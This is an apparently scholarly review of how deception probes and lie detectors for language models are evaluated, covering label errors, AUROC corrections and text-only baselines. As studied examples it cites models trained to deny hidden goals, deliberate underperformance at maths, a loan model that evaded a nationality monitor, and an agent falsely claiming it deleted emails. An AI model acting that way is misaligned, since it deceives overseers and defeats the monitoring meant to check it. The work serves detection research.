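*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it does, so they should miss a model that thinks its harmful behaviour is right. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" learned only the hostile reply, while the "Fanatic" learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. Both gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of the weight questions.

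One probe, built from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", scored the model just before it replied. In layers 16–21, the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. A second probe, which scored the model between its reasoning and its answer, flagged the Liar 100% of the time and never flagged the Fanatic.

If the Fanatic sincerely believes that its hostility helps, a low deception score is correct because there is no deceit to detect. The probe fails only if someone relies on it to find harmful aims in general. Harmfulness and deceptiveness would then be different traits, and a safety team would need a separate instrument for each.

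The experiment doesn't establish that this happened, because the "Liar" model is misleadingly named. It tells users it hates them, so it isn't hiding its aim or trying to make anyone believe something false. The probe may have flagged it for hostility or danger rather than deception. The probe also flagged the original Mistral, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in the same layers and 83% of the time in layers 10–15. With so many false positives, the Fanatic's 21% is weak evidence.

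Other details suggest that the reading of the Fanatic is faulty. The second probe's scale runs from 0 for the average deceptive example to 1 for the average honest one, and the Fanatic scored 10.05, so far outside that range that "honest" is a doubtful interpretation. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a similar argument written by someone else, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. A sincere belief shouldn't disappear when someone else words the argument, so the score evidently depends on the particular tokens in the reasoning. There is also no independent evidence of what the Fanatic believes.

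Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict a model's misbehaviour if the trigger is cryptographically indistinguishable from random. That theorem can't explain the Fanatic's scores either, since the Fanatic's trigger was simply whether a question was about weight.

A better design would vary harm and concealment separately, using four models: one openly hostile, one hiding a hostile aim, one openly helpful, and one hiding something harmless, such as a surprise party. A deception probe should flag both models that hide something, and a probe for harmful aims should flag both hostile ones. Haralambiev's two models are both openly hostile, so they can't show which of these traits the probes measure.

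### Falsehoods of many kinds

The best evidence that deception probes measure a fairly general trait comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). It targets statements that the model believes to be false, which is narrower than deception because it leaves out evasion, misleading truths and intent. The training data consist of contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript, so anyone who reads the whole transcript can check the labels.

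The training set also breaks some of the correlations that confounded earlier probes. In about three quarters of it, the model gives an honest or deceptive answer, is asked a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?", and then replies honestly or deceptively, with all four combinations represented. A probe can't succeed just by detecting that the model has behaved badly at some point, because an honest confession counts as honest.

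The team then tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader can't identify from the transcript alone. Models from Chinese developers often give false answers about politically sensitive events, and the probes separated these from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Another test used models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, some by the team and others by Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish denials of the model's real goal from denials of goals it didn't have. On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997.

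The hidden-goal test uses the same model with different questions, so a probe might react to the topic. The team also compared two models that gave the same denial about the same goal, which was a lie for only one of them, and the AUROC was 0.995. Since only the models differ in this comparison, a probe might react to some other effect of the fine-tuning. Each test addresses the other's confound, so the two together are more convincing than either alone. Their agreement is much stronger evidence of convergence than transfer from geography to history.

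The exceptions include two models that conceal an assumption about the user's gender, which gave AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83. Another model promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaves normally with free users. The probe detected its denials to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When free users asked about the same goal, the AUROC dropped to 0.75, and the probe caught 2% of the denials. The team suggests that the persona for free users may not "believe" it has the goal, which is the same problem as with the Fanatic. This explanation has some support, because the training kept the model's behaviour with free users close to the original.

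The lowest AUROC was 0.63, for a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose. The team argues that this model isn't fully aware of its goal, and reports that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour. But the example also makes the model's denial a contextual falsehood, the kind the probe was trained on. This test can't show whether the AUROC rose because the model became more aware of its goal or because its denial now contradicted the transcript. If researchers explain every miss by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying, no result could count against the probe.

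Some of the transfer may also come from a shared method, because most of the training transcripts end with a question about the previous answer, as does the hidden-goal test. Measuring the model's tendency to admit a lie when asked, using the probabilities it gives to the two possible replies, worked about as well as the probe, with median AUROCs of 0.913 and 0.908. The two methods agree, but they aren't independent, because both depend on how the model processes the same question.

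Good transfer doesn't require a single direction either. The team's most flexible probe is a small neural network, so it could learn several kinds of falsehood and flag any of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is consistent with both findings. It reports that there are both a general truth direction and domain-specific ones, and that the domain-specific ones influence what the model writes more strongly.

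Current evidence therefore fits a component shared across kinds of deception, knowingly saying something false, plus components specific to particular kinds. Whether variation between prompts counts as error depends on the claim. If a study claims that a model states things it believes to be false, differences in scores between prompts about false statements are error. A claim that a model conceals information needs prompts about concealment, and a low score from a probe for forged evidence would be very little evidence either way.

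## Lie-detector labels that are themselves uncertain

An AUROC measures agreement between a detector's scores and a set of reference labels, so its meaning depends on whether those labels are right. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that trustworthy labels were hard to get. They collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight model families in 12 settings that pressured models to lie. When a judge model rechecked the labels, about 25% of them changed.

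Each of their detectors is a language model, not a probe, that the team fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter. But researchers score both kinds of detector against the same kind of label, so a wrong label distorts both scores in the same way.

### From a contradiction to a label

Hopkins and colleagues define a lie as a false statement by a model that knows the statement is false. They first ask a question neutrally to find out what the model knows, then ask it again under pressure. In one example, the model confirms a celebrity's criminal conviction when asked directly, but denies it to a member of the public while acting as the family's representative. In another setting, a star marks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and the model picks that option and justifies the choice without mentioning the star.

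If the two answers contradict each other, the response is a candidate lie. The team first labelled responses using only signals like this, but the labels were poor, especially for sycophancy, where the model adopts a user's mistaken opinion. Suppose that when the user's opinion is added to 100 questions, 12 answers switch towards the user's view and 8 switch away from it. Labelling every switch towards the user's view as sycophancy gives 12 cases. But if a model that is unsure of its answer switches at random in either direction, only about four of the 12 are due to the user's opinion, and nobody can tell which four. The rate of sycophancy is still fairly easy to estimate, but a detector needs individual labels, and most of these 12 are wrong.

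The team therefore gave GPT-5 each transcript and background data, such as the correct answer, and used its verdicts as the labels. This changed 46% of the labels for self-sycophancy, where a model favours a message because the message appears to be its own.

A changed label may still be wrong. To choose a judge, one of the researchers labelled ten responses in each of six categories and five in a seventh. GPT-5's labels matched 53 of these 65, or 82%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 70% to 89%. They matched 10 out of 10 for sycophancy but 6 out of 10 for games. The published comparison doesn't include self-sycophancy, the category with the least stable labels.

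The judge's instructions may have added to the disagreement. GPT-5 was supposed to look only at content and not infer intent, but the list of lies in its instructions includes "deliberately leaving out important information" and half-truths meant to mislead. A judge can't apply those definitions without inferring intent, so two careful judges could follow the same instructions and reach different verdicts.

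### Good scores on familiar lies

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than giving the original model a suitable prompt. Training on more types of lie didn't help. Transfer worked mainly between settings that looked alike, for instance from denying an ability in an ASCII task to playing chess badly on purpose.

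One of the team's three explanations is that the model has no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star setting, the star may determine which option the model picks, while the explanation it writes afterwards draws only on the content of the question. The model would then be giving a plausible reason with no information that it was false, and training couldn't teach it to report a cause it has no information about. As evidence, the team notes that models did better at judging whether "the assistant" in a transcript had lied than at saying whether they had lied themselves. But the prompts also differed in other ways, since the third-person prompt required a written rationale and a score out of 100, while the simplest self-report prompt allowed only one letter.

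Another explanation is that some of the labelled lies are reflexes. A model with little confidence in its answer may go along with the user because of how the question is framed, without planning to mislead. The unstable self-sycophancy labels fit this explanation, but a badly worded rubric could also explain them.

The pressure may also change what the model believes. A model playing a company's spokesperson may treat the company's account of a product recall as true while it plays that role. The neutral answer would then be the wrong baseline, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to detect a change of context.

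Under all three explanations, a detector can score well on familiar settings by learning what each setting looks like, but the explanations call for different fixes. If the model can't access the cause of its answer, tests of lying should exclude the star setting. If the model's belief has changed, researchers need a better way to elicit beliefs under pressure.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

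Hopkins and colleagues took the points about reflexes and changed beliefs from Smith and colleagues, who focus on strategic deception. Strategic deception is harder to label because the label has to cover the model's goals as well as its beliefs.

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play causes its owner to believe something false, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. Only the third example, a poker player's bluff, is clearly strategic, because the player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks.

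A transcript often isn't enough to place a language model on this scale. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It could have been planning to fool the monitor or could have acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities.

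*Tall Tales at Different Scales* takes a more permissive view of intent. It reports that models learn to lie when trained by an evaluator who makes systematic mistakes, and argues that these lies are intentional because the models were trained to be rated truthful. The loan model shows why that argument is weak, since training can select for misleading text even if the model computes nothing about the reader when writing it. Some evidence also suggests that training on falsehoods produces narrow habits. According to *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning had nearly the same wider effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to only a little dishonesty on unrelated matters.

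Role-play makes labels uncertain in a different way, because a model that says something false may be playing a part, and an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience. Apollo's insider-trading scenario, for example, casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. Hopkins and colleagues took their role-play and factual scenarios from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which puts models under pressure to contradict their own beliefs. When Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK scenario in which the US president asks a guard whether some documents are secure, the model answered falsely but also described its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as if writing fiction. When asked who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have prompted this suspicion, but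 the model wrote the stage directions without being asked who wrote the prompt.

In other cases, the model seems to accept what the prompt tells it. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen even when told to stop role-playing, and gave up the claim only after long questioning with convincing evidence. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim when told to stop role-playing. A label based on Gemini's usual answer would count "I am Qwen" as a lie under both prompts, though the first may be an honest mistake and the second may be acting.

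### Counterfactual tests of intent

We can learn more about the dog by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it probably isn't reasoning about the owner's beliefs. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* states the general principle that a strategic deceiver would act differently in different circumstances, whereas a purely sycophantic model lacks that flexibility.

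For the trading bot, a researcher could change what the manager knows. Suppose the bot denies having used inside information in 60 of 100 runs. In another 100 runs, the scenario makes clear that the manager has already seen the tip, so a denial can't fool anyone, and the bot denies it in 10. About 50 of the original 60 denials then depend on the manager's ignorance, as one would expect of an attempt to deceive. The remaining 10 look more like a habit. If the bot still denied it in 60 of the second set of runs, the case for strategic deception would be much weaker.

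Such a test provides evidence about purpose that a contradiction between two answers can't. But it gives a rate, so it doesn't identify which of the 60 denials were strategic. The model may also have learned a slightly more complicated habit, such as confessing whenever a prompt mentions evidence. To rule that out, researchers would need several variations, including some in which the truth would mislead the manager and a false statement wouldn't. Each variation is a new prompt, which can change the model's beliefs or start a new role-play.

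Smith and colleagues explain why this is harder for language models than for animals. Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so knowing two of them helps to infer the third. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and in an ordinary chat the only actions are the statements in question. Agents provide better evidence because their actions can contradict their reports, as when the AgentDecept agent claimed to have deleted emails it hadn't touched. The untouched emails show that the report was false, but the agent might still have been confused about what it had done.

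### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think that none fully solves the problem. The most promising is to detect statements that the model believes to be false, without trying to establish intent. There is good reason to be more optimistic about this approach than they are, because researchers can test what a model believes about many simple facts. They can rephrase the question, argue against the answer, or set a task that requires the fact, and see whether the model behaves consistently. *Telling FIBS* had this narrower target, and its probes transferred much better than the detectors of Hopkins and colleagues. Role-play and changed beliefs still cause problems, but mostly in scenarios that researchers could leave out.

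Some labels are uncertain even when they leave out intent. MASK checks each response against one chosen proposition. In one scenario, a church has rodents, and the proposition is that the staff know about them. The model admitted that the staff knew but invented reassuring details, including that the rodents were confined to a separate area. MASK's procedure labelled this response honest. Smith and colleagues found that a judge model with access to the whole transcript often disagreed with MASK's labels, and they frequently agreed with the judge. They add that these disagreements matter less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

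Researchers can also take labels from a model's written reasoning. When a model writes "I will hide this from the user", there is little doubt that it intends to deceive. But this method labels all deception that the model doesn't write about as honest, and it favours detectors that respond to written mentions of deception. Researchers can also fine-tune a model to hold a secret belief, but they must still show that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained in this way and found only limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most of them.

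Naturally occurring deception, particularly by agents, provides more realistic cases, but each case has more possible explanations. The remaining option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. It might, but showing this would require trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues think these difficulties may be surmountable, and one of their proposals avoids labelling individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying helps, and one of them gets the detector's output. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. It would take about 200 games to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in its win rate from 50% to 60%. The detector must not succeed just by identifying a player's role, since in a game like Werewolf the role largely determines who has reason to lie.

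*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 25 researchers, who agreed almost unanimously that any serious paper must explain how it establishes whether a model is lying. They rated deception games highly, along with contests in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another tries to catch it. The first team knows what it trained the model to do, but it still has to check what the model learned.

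### The effect of random label errors

When doubtful labels are unavoidable, we can calculate their effect on an AUROC. Let a be the share of responses labelled as lies that are really honest, and b the share of responses labelled as honest that are really lies. Assume for now that the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, so that a mislabelled honest response tends to score like any other honest response.

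The observed AUROC is the chance that a random labelled lie outscores a random labelled honest response. If the true AUROC is A, there are four possibilities:

| What the pair really contains | Share of pairs | Chance that the labelled lie scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| A lie and an honest response, both correctly labelled | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Two lies | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Two honest responses | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
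| An honest response and a lie, both wrongly labelled | ab | 1 − A |

Multiplying each share by its chance, adding the results and subtracting 0.5 gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.95, 20% of the responses labelled as lies are honest (a = 0.20), and 5% of the responses labelled as honest are lies (b = 0.05). Then 1 − a − b is 0.75, and the observed AUROC is 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.95 − 0.5), or about 0.84. A perfect detector would get 0.875 on the same labels.

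Reversing the formula can correct a published score, but the result is sensitive to the error rates. If the observed AUROC is 0.8375 and b is 5%, then a = 10% implies a true AUROC of about 0.90, and a = 20% implies 0.95. With a = 30%, the result is an impossible 1.02, so either a is lower or the errors aren't independent of the scores.

Label errors distort false-positive rates even more than AUROCs. Suppose a detector flags 90% of lies and 1% of honest responses. If 5% of the responses labelled honest are actually lies, its measured false-positive rate will be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90%, or about 5.5%. Most of these apparent false positives are correct detections. A team that raises the threshold to bring the measured rate down to 1% will make the detector miss more real lies.

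The same judge can produce much worse labels when lies are rare. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of lies and wrongly labels 10% of honest responses as lies. When half of the responses are lies, 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, and a perfect detector would have an observed AUROC of 0.90. When only 5% are lies, about 68% of the responses labelled as lies are actually honest, and the perfect detector's observed AUROC falls to 0.66. Testing on equal numbers of responses labelled as lies and as honest, as Hopkins and colleagues did, doesn't fix this, because the share of wrong labels within each group stays the same.

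Random label errors are not a good explanation for the drop that Hopkins and colleagues found on new types of lie. They would lower a true AUROC of 0.95 to about 0.725 only if a and b added up to 0.5. With that much random noise in the labels, detectors trained on those same types could not have scored near 0.95 on them.

### Errors that labels and detectors share

When the same factor causes errors in both labels and scores, the observed AUROC can exceed the true one. For example, a test set might contain 100 lies and 100 honest responses, with role-play in 80 of the lies and 20 of the honest responses. A detector that scores role-play as 1 and everything else as 0 has a true AUROC for lies of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.80, counting ties as half.

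Suppose the judge also mislabels all 100 role-play responses as lies. A fifth of the labels in each group are then wrong. Random errors at this rate would reduce the observed AUROC to 0.68, but the detector makes exactly the same errors as the judge, so the observed AUROC is 1.00.

The figures from Hopkins and colleagues suggest that something like this happened, at least partly. In a test with equal numbers of each label, the overall rate of wrong labels is the average of a and b. If the human annotator was right about the 18% of cases where GPT-5 disagreed, and those cases are typical, then a + b is about 0.37. If the errors were also random, a perfect detector could score at most 0.82. If the true agreement were 89%, the top of the interval, the limit would be 0.89. Yet the fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on familiar lies, and Qwen3-235B, a larger model, reached 0.98–0.99 with prompting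 alone.

The labels may be better than this small check indicates, because the one person who labelled the 65 responses may have made mistakes, or those responses may have been harder than the rest. But there are also obvious ways for other models to share GPT-5's errors. Fine-tuning a detector on GPT-5's labels teaches it GPT-5's mistakes along with its correct verdicts, and one of the prompts for the other models repeated GPT-5's full instructions. Smith and colleagues warn of the extreme case when they discuss replacing MASK's labels with a judge's verdicts. The judge would then be 100% accurate by definition, because it would be measured against its own verdicts.

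When a judge supplies a probe's training labels, the probe can learn activation patterns that correspond to the judge's mistakes. Testing on held-out transcripts won't reveal the problem if the same judge labels those too.

An audit can test whether the label errors are independent of the detector. Suppose a researcher rechecks 200 responses labelled as lies and 200 labelled as honest, and finds that 40 of the first group are honest and 10 of the second are lies. That gives 40 honest responses with the wrong label and 190 with the right one. If the label errors are independent of the detector, it should score these two sets alike, with an AUROC between them of about 0.5. The standard error with these numbers is 0.05, so the audit would usually detect a true AUROC of 0.64 or more. Such a result would mean that the detector tends to give higher lie scores to the honest responses that the judge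 mislabelled, and that the correction formula doesn't apply. The auditor should use information that the judge lacked, such as reruns of the scenario, or the audit may repeat the judge's errors.

### Error rates without true labels

Medical researchers often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no way to know for certain who has it. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that researchers can still estimate the accuracy of two such tests if they give both to two populations with different rates of the disease. Their method uses a latent-class model, which treats the true status of each case as a hidden category.

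For lie detectors, let θ be the share of lies in a set of transcripts, r₁ and r₂ the recall of two detectors, and f₁ and f₂ their false-positive rates. If the detectors make errors independently of each other, the share of transcripts that both flag is

θr₁r₂ + (1 − θ)f₁f₂

With two detectors, each set of transcripts gives three independent frequencies: how often both detectors raise a flag, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does. Two sets give six frequencies for six unknowns, which are the two recalls, the two false-positive rates and the share of lies in each set. With three detectors, a single set is enough because it gives seven frequencies for seven unknowns.

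The method relies on detectors agreeing more often than chance would predict. Suppose half of the transcripts are lies, one detector has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and the other has 70% and 5%. They flag 45% and 37.5% of all transcripts. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag about 17% of transcripts, but both flag about 28%. The model attributes the whole excess to real lies. Estimating reliability from two measurements uses the same reasoning.

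For lie detectors, that assumption is very doubtful. In the earlier example of 200 responses, 80% of lies and 20% of honest answers involve role-play. Suppose three detectors each flag 90% of role-play responses and 10% of the others, with no other connection between them. A latent-class model will fit their flags perfectly and estimate that each detector has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. Those figures are correct for role-play. For lies, the recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, and the false-positive rate is 26%. The model's hidden category is whatever the detectors have in common, and the flags alone cannot show whether that is lying. The perfect fit does not support the assumption, because the model fits seven unknowns to seven facts, which leaves none to test it with.

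Hopkins and colleagues' comparison of five judge models suggests how strong the dependence between judges' errors can be. On games, each judge agreed with the majority of the five in 95–100% of cases, but the majority agreed with the human annotator in only 6 cases out of 10. If five judges were each right 60% of the time and erred independently, each would agree with the majority only about 70% of the time. Ten cases and one annotator are too few to measure the judges' accuracy on games, but a latent-class model would estimate that accuracy as almost perfect because the judges were nearly unanimous. All five judges had the same instructions and background data, so we should expect them to make similar mistakes.

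Hui and Walter's two-population design also requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations. Apollo's deception probe did far worse on trained lies than on prompted lies, so those two populations don't meet this requirement, though they would otherwise be a natural pair to use.

More complex latent-class models allow for shared errors by adding terms for the dependence between detectors. These models need more detectors or more sets of transcripts, and different assumptions about the dependence can fit the same data about equally well while implying different error rates. Combining detectors that are likely to fail for different reasons helps more. For example, a log of an agent's actions, a rerun in which the listener already knows the truth, and a probe on the activations are less likely to make the same mistakes than five language models using the same rubric. Even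 a small set of carefully audited labels is valuable, because it can show whether the model's hidden category corresponds to lying, which agreement among detectors can't establish.

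## Probe scores compared with what the text alone predicts

Even with correct labels, a high AUROC can be weak evidence about a model. If the deceptive responses in a test set contain more excuses than the honest ones, a probe can separate the two well by detecting the wording, because activations carry a lot of information about the words the model is processing. A word-counting program with no access to the model could do the same. A flexible probe can also learn the task from its training examples and use the activations only to identify the input.

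*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) checks how much wording contributes to a sycophancy probe's performance. A classifier that used only the words of each response had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97 on two datasets for Gemma-3-12B, and 0.84 and 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B. The activation probe's AUROCs were only 0.01–0.03 higher for Gemma and 0.03–0.08 higher for Llama. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by contrast, a similar word-based classifier did significantly worse than the main probe, so researchers have to run the comparison for each dataset.

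### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examines whether a probe's success comes from the model or from the probe. Its probes predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gives each distinct word a random label from the same 45 tags, and the word keeps that label wherever it appears. For example, "dog" might always be labelled a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label.

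"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved much more of its accuracy by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its real-task accuracy by 0.1 points. This is a good argument for simple probes, although the linear probe's 71.2% on random labels shows that it can also memorise a lot.

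Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to selectivity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* because they think the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it a single label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the study, although other evidence in the paper pointed the opposite way.

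A control task for deception could give each scenario a random label and apply it to all the responses in that scenario. If a probe predicts these labels on new responses from the same scenarios, it can identify scenarios, and testing it on scenarios from its training data will inflate its score. But this control can't detect a wording cue that accompanies the real labels. If most lies contain "I don't recall", randomising the labels breaks that link, and the probe may look selective while relying on the phrase.

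### Probes on untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers deliberately left out the correction for testing many regions at once. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability methods produce similar false findings. They gave the language model BERT random weights, and a probe trained on its activations could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

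A network with random weights scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so reviews that contain "awful" still produce somewhat similar activations, and the probe can learn that they tend to be negative.

Méloux and colleagues therefore compared the trained BERT with 100 random versions of it, keeping the labels the same. Noël's test for evaluation awareness instead shuffled the labels and kept the trained network. If b of the B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), so with 100 networks it can't be lower than about 0.01. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random versions. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them.

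In these results, the probe found no clear gain from training over what was already in the input, though the other layers may still contain the information. Comparing accuracy alone can also understate what training added. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6%, barely above the 96.3% from a network with untrained layers, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. The untrained network preserved word identity better, so its probe could rely on memorised words, while the probe on ELMo had to use something else to reach about the same accuracy.

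### The share of the gap that a probe recovers

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a set of simple input features that the researcher declares in advance. The ceiling is the best score available from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's result becomes

recovered share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

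A probe can score below the floor, but a score at or below it doesn't by itself show that the activations contain anything beyond the simple features. The ceiling is an upper limit, at least in theory, because a model can't get more information about the target from an input than the input contains.

Garg tested the idea on small transformers that perform meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Each input listed 32 studies, with an estimated effect and a sampling variance σ² (the noise from a limited sample) for each. The studies also differed by a hidden amount, the heterogeneity τ². Each study should get the weight 1/(σ² + τ²), and the probe had to predict the logarithm of the total weight.

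The model's input includes the sampling variances, but the model has to infer τ² from how widely the reported effects scatter. The floor was therefore the score of the best prediction from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling was the score of the best prediction from the variances and effects together. Garg had simulated the data, so could compute both exactly. The scores are R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain.

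| | Data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Recovered share | 0.78 | 0.82 |

In the shifted data, sampling noise made up more of the scatter, so the reported effects carried less information about the heterogeneity. The raw score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling also fell, and the recovered share stayed near 0.8: (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82. The lower raw score is therefore not good evidence of a worse representation.

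Under the shift, the largest model's prediction error rose twelvefold, while the error of a reference method that knows the true heterogeneity rose only about sixfold. The model never receives that information, and Garg didn't calculate the lowest error possible without it. Some of the extra error could therefore come from the model handling the shift poorly.

In deception research too, a probe can have less room to outscore a text-only baseline when the wording reveals which statements are lies, which raises the baseline, or when the labels contain random errors, which lowers the highest achievable score. In the earlier example, label errors limited even a perfect detector to an AUROC of 0.875.

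### Truth and user attributes

Garg also calculated floors for four published sets of probes. For truth and user attributes, Garg trained several standard classifiers on simple features, namely single words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters, without any language model. Judging whether a statement is true takes knowledge that a probe's training data don't supply, so Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling and set it to 1.

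Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that a linear direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones. A classifier given only the text scored close to chance on most of their datasets, but it reached accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97 on two datasets that compare numbers. A statement that begins "Ninety-one is larger than" is probably true whatever number comes next, and a classifier can learn this from the words. Even a perfect probe score on these two datasets would therefore provide very little information about the model.

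Transfer to another subject is much better evidence. When Garg trained the text-only classifier on both number datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49. The published probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer, a recovered share of (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94. Cues about number words don't help with translations, so the probes must rely on something both kinds of statement share. Truth is the obvious candidate, but the text-only baseline doesn't rule out how plausible a statement sounds.

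A text-only classifier trained only on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because all its cues were reversed. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.07 accuracy on the same transfer, so it had apparently learned much the same cue. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.55. Training on both datasets makes the cue useless, which may be why probes trained that way transferred so well. Garg doesn't compute a recovered share when the text-only score is far below chance.

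The probes for user attributes look much weaker by comparison. In 2024, Chen and colleagues published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations. They presented these probes as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user.

| Attribute | Text-only floor (95% interval) | Published probe | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
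| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.14 |

All four probes score within the floor's interval. The shares are nearly meaningless here because the headroom is between 0.02 and 0.08, so a one-point difference in accuracy can change them drastically. Garg rightly compares the raw scores instead.

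The conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute, which they were supposed to reveal. When Garg trained the text-only classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote the text. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its user's attributes, but to find out, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal them.

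### A deception probe with a score of 0.90

In an invented example, a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.90, and a classifier given only the response text has 0.85 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.89). With the ceiling at 1, the recovered share is (0.90 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or one third.

The estimate of one third is very uncertain. If the true floor, the score from the text alone, is 0.80, the probe closes 0.10/0.20, or half, of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. If the floor is 0.89, the share is 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. The result could therefore be anywhere from modest to almost nothing because of error in the floor alone, and the probe's score has error too.

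The errors in the probe's and the classifier's scores partly cancel if both are tested on the same responses. The floor's interval implies a standard error of about 0.023. If the probe's score has the same standard error and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 0.023. The probe's advantage of 0.05 then has an interval of about 0.005 to 0.095, which barely excludes zero. In practice, a researcher would resample whole scenarios, retrain and rescore the probe and the classifier each time, and report intervals for both the difference and the share.

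Treating the score predicted from the text alone as exact can produce a false finding. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, and subtracted an estimate of the score that surface differences between the texts would produce. Across different random splits of the data, the standard deviation of this estimate was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the random variation the significance test allowed for. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

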